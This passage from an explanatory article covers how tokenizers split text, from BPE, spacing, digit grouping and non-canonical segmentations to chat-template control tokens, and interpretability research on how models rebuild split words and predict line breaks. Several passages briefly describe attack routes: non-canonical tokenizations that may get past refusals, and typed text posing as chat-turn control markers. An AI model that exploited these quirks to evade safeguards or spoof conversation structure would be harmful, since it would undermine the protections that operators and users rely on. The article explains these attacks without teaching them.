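# How tokenization quirks shape language models' internal circuits and open them to attack

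## What does a tokenizer do, and where do its quirks come from?

A tokenizer turns text into the numbers a language model works on, and turns the model's output back into text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks such as a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. Each token has its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model, a neural network that writes by predicting one token after another, receives these numbers and never the letters. Engineers usually settle the tokenizer before they train the model, and their choices have side effects. For example, a word gets a different number when it has a space in front of it, and a typo can turn one token into five. Models must process text despite these effects, and researchers have looked inside them for the parts that do this. Attackers exploit some of the same effects in jailbreaks (inputs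 that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse) and in prompt injection (for instance, text in a document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction).

Giving the model single letters would remove most of these oddities but make every text much longer. An English token is about four characters long, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text for the model that reads raw bytes (the units in which computers store text, one per English letter) and 471 gigabytes for the model with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2.

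Using whole words as tokens would keep sequences short, but no word list is complete. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) took up this problem for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. These systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not output a name or German compound that was missing from the list. Single letters did poorly in their early trials, and splitting text into letters also makes sequences longer, which increases the distance over which a network must carry information. They instead used pieces between letters and words in size, which they found with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method borrowed from data compression.

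### Byte-pair encoding by hand

BPE learns its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters as tokens, counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it appears. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the engineers want.

Sennrich and colleagues give a sample small enough to work through on paper: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word starts as separate letters followed by an end-of-word mark, "·". The letters "e" and "s" stand side by side in "newest" and "widest", which makes 6 + 3 = 9 occurrences. The pairs "s" + "t" and "t" + "·" also score 9, and the program takes whichever it counted first. So "es" becomes a token. This changes the other counts: "w" + "e" had 8 occurrences at the start and now has 2, because the second "e" of "newest"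 has gone into "es". Ten rounds give these merges:

| Round | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now holds 21 entries: ten letters, the end mark and ten merged tokens. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For example, the word "lowest" does not appear in the sample. Rounds 1 to 3 build "est·", rounds 4 and 5 build "low", and no other merge applies, so the tokenizer encodes the word as "low" + "est·".

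That split happens to match the word's grammatical parts, but it was based only on frequency, which often produces splits that don't. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "democratically", which is split into " democr" + "atically" even though " democratic" and "ally" are both in the vocabulary. Spelling mistakes disrupt tokenization more. In the toy vocabulary, "newest" is a single token, but "newset" is split into "new", "s", "e", "t" and "·", so the two sequences have no token in common.

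Two alternatives to BPE are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece, common in models of the BERT family, also merges pairs, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text. It encodes a word by repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits. Unigram instead starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and discards those that contribute least to the likelihood. Developers can also have it sample among segmentations, so that a model sees the same word split in different ways during training. Most of today's models use BPE, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?*, and split each text in only one way.

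### Spaces, line breaks and leftover fragments

Most modern tokenizers run BPE on bytes instead of characters. *Pruned BPE* (2026) describes the standard vocabulary as 256 byte tokens, some reserved special tokens, and enough merged tokens to fill the remaining places. Because every byte has a token, text in any script can be encoded, if necessary one byte at a time.

These tokenizers have also dropped the end-of-word mark. They attach the space before a word to the word, so a word at the start of a text or after an opening quotation mark is a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. In one GPT vocabulary that Simon Willison (2026) searched, " David" with the space is token 3271 and "David" without it is token 11006. Capitalizing a word can also change its token.

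Much of a tokenizer's treatment of spaces comes from pre-tokenization, a step before BPE that cuts the text into chunks using a fixed pattern. Merges never cross chunk boundaries, so "New York" cannot become one token in most vocabularies. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes the pattern that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A leading space joins the word after it, so if four spaces separate two words, the first three form a chunk and the fourth joins the second word. White space that ends in a line break stays in one chunk, even across several blank lines, and a run of punctuation keeps any line break that follows it. A line break after a full stop can therefore belong to a different token from one after a letter. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) suggests, without measuring the effect, that splitting off the last space probably hurts computer code, since a four-space indent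 in Python becomes three spaces plus one.

The patterns used by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, from Meta's family of open models, group digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". Zheng and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model a thousand additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. It got 36.5% right with the normal grouping and 70.2% when they grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas.

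Another quirk is that a vocabulary can contain tokens the tokenizer never uses, even when it encodes its own sample. After ten rounds in the toy example, "es", "est", "lo", "ne" and "new" are all in the vocabulary, but longer tokens have absorbed every occurrence of them. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing with "safeguar", which in their data never occurred outside "safeguard", and *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) gives the example "entucky". Sun and colleagues measure the effect with the ratio F1 / (F1 + F2), where F1 counts how often a token remains in the encoded text and F2 counts how often a longer token absorbs it. In the toy sample, "low" remains a token in "lower" but is absorbed into "low·", so it scores 2/7, or 0.29, while "new" scores 0. A low score alone would also flag useful prefixes such as "re", so they added a second condition, that the token has only a few usual neighbours.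 The test typically catches fragments like " includ", which can be followed by little besides "e", "ing", "es" and "ed".

By this test, leftover fragments make up 8.1% of the English entries in Llama 3's vocabulary, 8.0% in a recent OpenAI vocabulary, 10.4% in Gemma 3's and 5.1% in that of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The thresholds were stricter for the first three than for Qwen, so the figures show that fragments are common but are a poor basis for comparing the tokenizers. Deleting fragments can split ordinary words into more tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the merge that produces "rastructure" from a Qwen tokenizer, and "Infrastructure" went from one token to three because the tokenizer builds it from that fragment. Entries that rarely occur alone get little training, and some become glitch tokens, which the model handles abnormally.

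These details all vary between tokenizers. When Anthropic changed its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Willison counted 7,335 tokens for a prompt that had taken 5,039 under Opus 4.6.

### One text, many segmentations

BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always splits the same text the same way. This split is the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually permits others. Llama 3 splits "penguin" into "p" + "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which together form a non-canonical tokenization of the same word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). Both tokenizations produce identical text when joined, so nobody can tell them apart from the text alone. The model receives different numbers for each, however, and an attacker who can choose those numbers may use this to get around the model's refusals.

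How many segmentations can a text have? A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters. Each gap either has a cut or has none, whatever happens at the other gaps, so there are at most 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^(n−1) possibilities. For the seven letters of "penguin" that makes 2^6 = 64. (In a byte-level tokenizer n counts bytes, and a character outside plain English text can take several.)

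Real vocabularies allow fewer segmentations, because every piece must have an entry. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) gives the example of "dog" with a vocabulary of "d", "o", "g", "do" and "og". A three-letter string has at most four segmentations, but "dog" has only three here because the whole word is not in the vocabulary. In an example from *Objective vs. Search* (2026), the vocabulary is "a", "aa" and "aaa", and all four segmentations of "aaa" are valid.

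The number of possible segmentations still grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 segmentations of "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary. Six letters allow at most 32, so the count presumably includes the space marker that Llama 2's tokenizer puts before a word, which raises the maximum to 64. Their paper's abstract has more than 10^267 segmentations. A model normally puts nearly all its probability on the canonical segmentation, the one used in training, but they found exceptions among rare words. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical segmentation "Hyp", "nop", "atu", "rist" received 0.04% of the probability, while "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" received 99.48%.

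### Control tokens and the chat template

Some vocabulary entries, called control tokens or special tokens, don't represent writing but mark structure, such as the start of a text, the start of a speaker's turn, the end of a message, or the result of a tool. Engineers reserve numbers for them and leave them out of merge learning.

A chat model needs control tokens because, like every language model, it continues a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. A conversation therefore has to be converted into such a sequence first. The chat template does this by wrapping each message in a fixed pattern of control tokens and text. Suppose a user types "Can you introduce yourself". In a format that Willison reproduces, the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, a line break, those four words, a marker that ends the message, another line break, and a marker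 that opens the assistant's turn. Whatever the model writes after that is the reply.

Chat formats vary, even between models fine-tuned from the same base model. One format in Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* marks the beginning and end of the user's messages but not of the assistant's.

Anyone can type the characters in a control token's name. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is token 32001, but the same characters encoded as ordinary text become six ordinary tokens. Willison warns that many programs don't distinguish the marker from the typed text, so text from a user or a web page can pass as a real marker.

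### Inside the model

The model first looks up each token's number in a table, which supplies a long list of numbers, the token's embedding. The embedding starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel. The layers contain two kinds of parts that write to it. An attention head gathers information from other positions, in these models only from earlier ones and its own. An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), a bank of many simple units or neurons, works on each position separately. In a common arrangement, one layer performs two additions at every position:

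x ← x + (output of the attention heads, which read this and earlier positions)

x ← x + (output of the MLP block, which reads this position only)

Llama 3's canonical tokenization splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". The embedding of "enguin" contains no information about the "p" before it, and only attention can combine information from the two tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

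Researchers have two main ways to find out what such a vector contains and what it does. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the values inside it as it runs, to predict a property such as whether a token ends a word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ just enough to change the answer, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer moves. Ablation, a cruder intervention, switches a component off, often by setting its output to zero. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) cautions that ablation can hurt a model for reasons unrelated to the component's job. Researchers therefore need a baseline to compare the damage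 with.

A circuit is a small set of components that together produce some behaviour. To show that a circuit is dedicated to a formatting task, such as tracking line breaks, a causal intervention on it must harm that task much more than other tasks. The intervention should also do more harm than the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same kind. Finding line-break information in the circuit with a probe, or showing that the task fails without the circuit, is not enough, because a component that every task needs would also pass those tests.

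Many circuits would fail this test. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each task, they measured how much more accuracy fell when they removed the task's own circuit than when they removed the other tasks' circuits, on average. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Removing most of these circuits hurt their own tasks, but it hurt the other tasks about as much. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which was an attention sink, a head that directs most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied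 a lot between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the examples. These results are a reason to require stronger evidence for formatting circuits, but they don't rule them out, because none of the six tasks concerned the layout of text.

Some components are specific to one kind of task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on groups of internal features for facts about countries, translating words and changing verb forms. Removing the country features left accuracy at or near 100% in most other cases. Removing the verb features lowered accuracy on every task, in places to between 62% and 73%, so they are a poor candidate for a task-specific component.

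## How do models put split words back together?

A model has to combine the fragments of a split word, such as "p" + "enguin", before its later layers can use the word. Interpretability researchers call this step detokenization, a term from *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 article by Elhage, Hume and colleagues in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained models with an activation function meant to make single neurons easier to interpret, then looked at the text on which each neuron fired most strongly. Many neurons in the early layers fired on the last token of a split word, such as one that fired on "ing" when it completed "Trend" + "ing". Near the output, they found neurons with the opposite role, which help the model write a word one token at a time. One fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers".

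This evidence is suggestive but weak. A neuron's strongest activations can fit a simple rule that its weaker ones don't follow, and Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons this way. A list of examples also doesn't show what the model would lose without the neuron.

### The whole word at the last fragment

These models read from left to right, so the complete word is first available at its last fragment. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for whole words there. They split words that are normally one token into two to five tokens at random and ran them through Llama 2-7B. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last fragment with every entry in the embedding table. By layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time, and for 93.2% of words it was the closest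 in at least one layer. When they instead added typos, which also break words into unfamiliar fragments, the closest entry was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no entry in the table to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector at each word's last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Those words may be missing from what Kaplan and colleagues call the model's inner lexicon, or the prompt may have failed to bring them out.

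Kaplan and colleagues also found signs that attention and MLP blocks play different roles. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attends much more to the first than a one-token word does to the word before it. That attention then falls by up to 90%. A few layers later, MLP outputs begin to resemble the whole word, before the residual stream does. To test whether these outputs matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" + "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs at "ing" that resembled "eating", which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs changed little.

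That test is somewhat circular, because they deleted the outputs that looked like the word and then checked whether the word was still visible. A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When asked for the capital of a country whose name had been split in two, the model was right 88% of the time. Deleting random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and deleting those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

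The whole word becomes readable at its last fragment, but the fragments become harder to read there. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at a single position. After the early layers, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens at most positions, but their accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a split word. The same happened with names. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon could not identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars".

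Feucht and colleagues turned this erasure into a score for finding the units a model treats as single items. Let a drop be the probability that a probe gives the correct token at layer 1, minus the probability at layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens, the score is

ψ = (drops for tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens before it) / (1 + 2n)

"Calgary", split into "Cal" + "g" + "ary", has n = 3 and gives seven drops. At each of the three positions, probes test for the tokens one and two places back, and at "ary" another probe tests for "ary" itself. Drops raise the score for the four probes that test for tokens inside "Calgary" and lower it for the three that test for tokens before it. The score is therefore highest when a model erases the tokens within a unit but not those before it.

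However, it is a poor way to list the model's vocabulary. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were split words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences it picked out were split words or names, and others included longer phrases and pieces of code. A failed probe also does not show whether the model has discarded the information or stored it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

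### Which fragments attract each other

Attention has to pair the right tokens for any of this to work. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that some of this pairing is visible in a model's weights, without running any text through it. They studied the smallest GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The input to its first attention layer at position i is thus (eᵢ + pᵢ)/σᵢ, where e is the token's embedding, p is the position's vector and σ is a scaling factor. Multiplying out the formula for a head's attention score splits it into six terms. One of them compares only the two tokens:

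eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here W is a matrix fixed by the head's weights, i is the current position and j is an earlier one. Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and computed this term for all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary. In head 7, " sap" scored highest and "Al" second, completing "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores separated pairs that are common in real text from other pairs well, with an AUROC of 0.88 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Head 1's AUROC was 0.40, because it favours earlier copies of the same token.

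Two of the other terms depend on position and together favour nearby tokens, so the first layer is predisposed to attend to tokens that are both close and likely partners. The weights don't show how the model avoids merging a complete one-token word with whatever comes before it. Kamoda and colleagues leave this "switch" to future work. Head 7 also pairs " Jackson" with " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", so it links names as well as the pieces of split words.

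### One word, two cuts

None of this work had identified which parts of the early layers carry which information. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, set out to do so with words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer encodes as one token. They fed each word to the model twice, once whole and once artificially cut, and measured how closely the results agreed. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of two vectors:

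canonicity = cos(vector at the last fragment, vector at the whole word)

Both vectors come from layer 30. Busigin and Pinter number layers from zero, so this is the second-to-last of 32, and their "layer 1" is the model's second layer. A canonicity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

One of their examples is "advanced". After the arbitrary cut " ad" + "vanced", the model predicts almost the same continuations as after the whole word, such as "technology". After " advance" + "d", which follows English grammar, it instead predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The next table shows some of the words with the widest gap between their best and worst cuts.

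| Word | Good cut (canonicity) | Bad cut (canonicity) | Likeliest next tokens after the bad cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own (0.96) | show + n (0.29) | ights, roll, eth |
| median | med + ian (0.92) | media + n (0.26) | ation, in, ama |
| cried | c + ried (0.92) | cr + ied (0.29) | ie, it, e |
| gender | g + ender (0.98) | ge + nder (0.36) | 8, k, - |

In the first two rows, the leftover "n" becomes the start of "nights" or "nation". "Cried" and "gender" seem to fail differently, so a stray final letter can't be the only cause. Over the full set of words, canonicity tracks the model's behaviour well. Split words in the top fifth for canonicity lead to the same most likely next token as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth.

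### Attention sends a signal and the MLP builds the word

To separate the roles of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that works with one that fails, keeping one token the same. Some pairs share the last token. For example, " po" + "or" works for "poor" (0.91), while " err" + "or" fails for "error" (0.48), so the difference must come from the first token, through attention. Other pairs share the first token, such as " fo" + "lder", which works for "folder" (0.94), and " fo" + "od", which fails for "food" (0.51). Attention draws on the same first token in both, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second. Busigin and Pinter built more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

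They then used activation patching at the last fragment, copying each component's output from the successful run into the failing one and measuring how far the result moved towards the successful word, for example from "error" towards "poor". In the pairs that share a last token, the similarity to the successful word averaged 0.44 without a patch and 0.91 in the successful run. Patching the attention output of layer 1 raised it to 0.69, which closes (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53% of the gap. No component in layer 0 had any effect, and no other single component in any layer had as large an effect as the layer 1 attention output.

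In the pairs that share a first token, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs were already nearly identical. Patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. The equal figures come from separate experiments, so they should not be added together. So attention delivers information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the fragment at its own position.

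Most of the attention signal comes from three heads. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% those two results add up to, so the heads work jointly. Their effect comes from the content they copy from the first fragment, since patching their attention patterns made almost no difference. The signal is faint. The vectors these heads write have an average cosine similarity of just 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a nudge towards the word, which the MLP needs in order to build it.

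The patches also change what the model predicts. The attention patch raised the share of failing runs whose most likely next token matched that of the successful word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 3.9% for a patch from an unrelated word. The MLP patch had a similar effect. The successful cuts themselves reached about 60%, so a single patch in layer 1 recovers less than half of the difference in behaviour.

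Words split into more fragments need more layers, because information from the first fragment passes through the ones in between. Patching the whole residual stream at the last fragment closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-fragment words, layer 5 for three-fragment words and layer 6 for six-fragment words. Corrupting all the middle fragments at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words.

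### Other models and other cuts

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers needed depended on how the model represents position. Six of the models, including Llama 2, use rotary encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. For words split into two pieces, these models closed 80% of the gap by layers 1 to 3. Five models use a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, and took until layers 5 to 10. The remaining model, BLOOM, penalizes distant tokens directly. It closed 80% of the gap at layer 5 for words in two pieces, but took until layer 17 for words in four.

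Size doesn't explain why some models take more layers than others. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-6.7B (6.7 billion) use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, took until layer 1, and OPT-6.7B, which has learned positions, took until layer 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with direct access to relative position can pick out the preceding fragment in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first work out which tokens are adjacent. In the two larger GPT-2 models they tested, patching the entire residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so the pairings Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer's weights are at most the beginning of the process.

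An independent group got similar results by cutting text into single characters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, used chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Depending on the model and the set of questions, they could read between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the internal vectors at some layer. They then subtracted the recovered word from the residual stream:

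h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here h is the vector at one of the word's characters, w is the direction that stands for the word in the model's output table, and ⟨h, w⟩ measures how much of w is in h. Doing this from the early layers onwards made the models much worse at answering questions, while starting in late layers had little effect. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the first five layers also made fewer words recoverable.

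These experiments support the claim that models rebuild words early and then depend on them. But the amount of recovery poorly predicts how well different model families handle split words. Qwen2.5 recovered fewer tokens than Llama 3.2 but lost far less accuracy on text split into characters. The timing of recovery matters more. In Llama 3.2, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing those caused most of the drop in performance.

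### Lookup or composition?

Kaplan and colleagues propose that the MLP uses the signal it receives to look up the word. Earlier research treated MLP blocks as a memory in which a neuron responds to a pattern by adding a stored vector to the residual stream. A familiar combination of fragments would then retrieve a stored word. Some form of storage seems necessary, because the meanings of many words don't follow from their pieces. As Feucht and colleagues point out, nobody could derive the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling".

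Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously. When they multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by a factor α, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined at higher values. They conclude that the lack of a step or threshold rules out discrete retrieval.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Scaling the MLP's output shows how the rest of the network responds to more or less of a vector, but not how the MLP produced it. Even if the MLP had retrieved the whole vector from a lookup table, adding half of it would still move the residual stream part of the way towards the word, and canonicity could rise just as smoothly. A more direct test would be to gradually weaken the incoming attention signal and check whether the MLP's output fades or switches abruptly.

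The two positions also differ less than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word and more than one layer may store the same word. Many neurons that each respond partly to a pair of fragments would fit that description, and their sum could look continuous.

Model families may also differ. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, took 3,432 English words, ran the two halves of each through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They fitted a single rotation to align these sums with the vectors of the whole words, then checked on held-out words whether each sum was closest to the correct word's vector. It often was in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse at every depth, which suggests that simple addition captures much of how these models relate words to their parts.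 In Llama 3, the match was moderate at the embedding table and disappeared almost immediately after it. But when Llama 3 received both halves together, so that attention could link them, the sums matched well in its middle layers. Peng and colleagues take this as a possible sign that Llama memorizes more. The method compares only finished vectors, so it can't show which operation produced them.

The stored units, if there are any, needn't be whole words. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the repeat-the-word method to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L" + "ay" + "la". They could read "Lay" at the second token after the first layer, and "Layla" at the third token after the fifth layer. Similar gradual merging appeared in several languages, including Gujarati. Models rely on this merging far more in such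 languages than in English. Odia, for instance, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content.

Some developers now build a lookup table into the model. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model that looks up a vector for the last few tokens at each position and adds it to the residual stream through a context-dependent gate. Such a table could supply a vector for a common split word, leaving less for the early layers to assemble.

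### How dedicated is the machinery?

Attention in layer 1 also carries information between whole words, so Busigin and Pinter checked how much of their result this explains. They made 1,000 two-word sequences and paired those that end in the same word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", then patched the attention output as before. Because these sequences have no one-token version, the researchers instead measured similarity to the final vector of the successful or donor run for this comparison. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words.

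A roughly eightfold difference is good evidence that the layer is specialized, but it doesn't establish a dedicated circuit. The comparison covers the attention output but not the MLP. It also measures how much information a patch transfers, not what the model loses without the component. A stricter test would remove heads 24, 27 and 28 and compare the drop in performance on split words with the drop on unrelated tasks and the drop from removing three random heads.

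"The cat" is also an easy contrast, because the two words don't form a unit. Phrases such as "Star Wars" or "ice cream" would be harder, and two findings suggest they would overlap more with split words. Feucht and colleagues found the same erasure in names as in split words, and GPT-2's head 7 matches first names with surnames as readily as it matches "sap" with "iens". The early layers may specialize in combining neighbouring tokens into one meaning, whether the tokens are pieces of a word or whole words in a name or phrase.

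The most detailed causal evidence also comes from words that the tokenizer would never have split, because Busigin and Pinter need a one-token version of each word as a reference. This excludes rare words, technical terms and most unusual names. Kaplan and colleagues could read many naturally split words at their last fragment, but nobody has yet shown that the same heads and MLP reassemble those words.

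## What machinery handles line breaks, spaces and layout?

Emails, court rulings and source code often wrap at a fixed width, and a model trained on them learns to predict where each line ends. To do this, it has to learn how many characters each token contains, because the token's ID doesn't reveal it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, predicts line breaks reliably by the third line of a text, at widths from 15 to 150 characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how it does this, from the embeddings to the output.

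### One line, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues' main example limits lines to 50 characters. The first two lines are 49 and 47 characters long, and the third so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit. In a second version, they changed the atomic number to 50 so that the next word is "tin", which fits.

| | "tin" | "aluminum" |
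|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Length of next word, with its space | 4 | 9 |
| Length of line with that word | 46 | 51 |
| Correct next token | tin | line break |

The limit does not appear in the text. A line break shows only that the next word didn't fit. The first line has 49 characters and the next word is "the", so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52, and "aluminum" would fit if it were 51 or 52. Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

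The character count starts from the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the adding. At the start of a line, each head attends to the last line break, which serves as an attention sink, and writes a default estimate. One head does this for about the first four tokens, and at roughly four characters per token, its default is 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Further into the line, a head spreads its attention over recent tokens and writes a higher estimate, adjusted for tokens longer or shorter than average. No single head is accurate alone, but the sum of the five accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

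The model represents the sum as a position on a curve rather than as a single number that grows along the line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages lay along a twisted curve that fits almost entirely into six dimensions. They call this curve a manifold, a shape that looks like a straight line or flat surface up close. They also found ten features (directions in the model's activations that an automated method picks out) that each respond to one stretch of the curve. One feature that is active at "called" responds to counts between about 35 and 55. The stretches overlap and get wider at higher counts.

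A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts fairly distinct while using few dimensions. On a straight line, the model would need vectors of very different lengths to keep 150 counts apart, and its normalization steps would undo much of the difference. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. The count is still rough after layer 1, where probes are typically off by about five characters, but later layers sharpen it.

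The model then has to compare the count with the line width. The vectors at earlier line breaks contain the lengths of the lines they end, on a similar curve. Some heads in a later layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, match the two curves with an offset. A simplified version with circles shows how this works. Suppose count i sits at angle iδ on one circle and width k sits at angle kδ on another. If a head rotates the first circle by ε steps, its attention score is

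score = cos((i + ε − k) δ)

The attention score is highest when k = i + ε, where i is the character count, k is the line width and ε is the number of characters remaining. With ε = 8, the head attends most strongly to the line break when the count is 42 and the width is 50, and equally strongly at 62 and 70, so the same head works for lines of any width. If the count and width were each represented by a single number, the score would be proportional to i × k, which only grows as lines get longer and has no peak near the end of the line.

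A single boundary head can't track how much space remains on a line, since one such head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length. It may use the longest line or an average weighted towards recent lines.

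Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. The two quantities vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a plane distinguished tokens followed by a line break from others with an AUROC of 0.91. In the "aluminum" example, a feature for the planned word and a feature for the approaching edge together activate a third, which raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when a word just fits.

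This step uses only the most likely next word. A more thorough method would add up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit on the line and assign the total to the line break, but Haiku's predictions don't follow that pattern.

The circuit also has to handle tokenization quirks. Haiku's vocabulary includes a token that adds no characters but capitalizes the next word. The token and its word must stay together, so a line break has to come before both. Some line-break features respond to this token when the word after it is too long to fit. The model also uses earlier line breaks. A separate family of features records how much room was left at the end of a line. If eight characters were left, the next word was probably too long to fit there.

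### Testing the circuit

To test whether the model uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace from the residual stream in one early layer. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Removing the character-count subspace made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed them otherwise.

In a second test, they changed the count instead of deleting it. At the word "called", they subtracted the average vector for the true count, 42, and added the average vector for another count c:

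a ← a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

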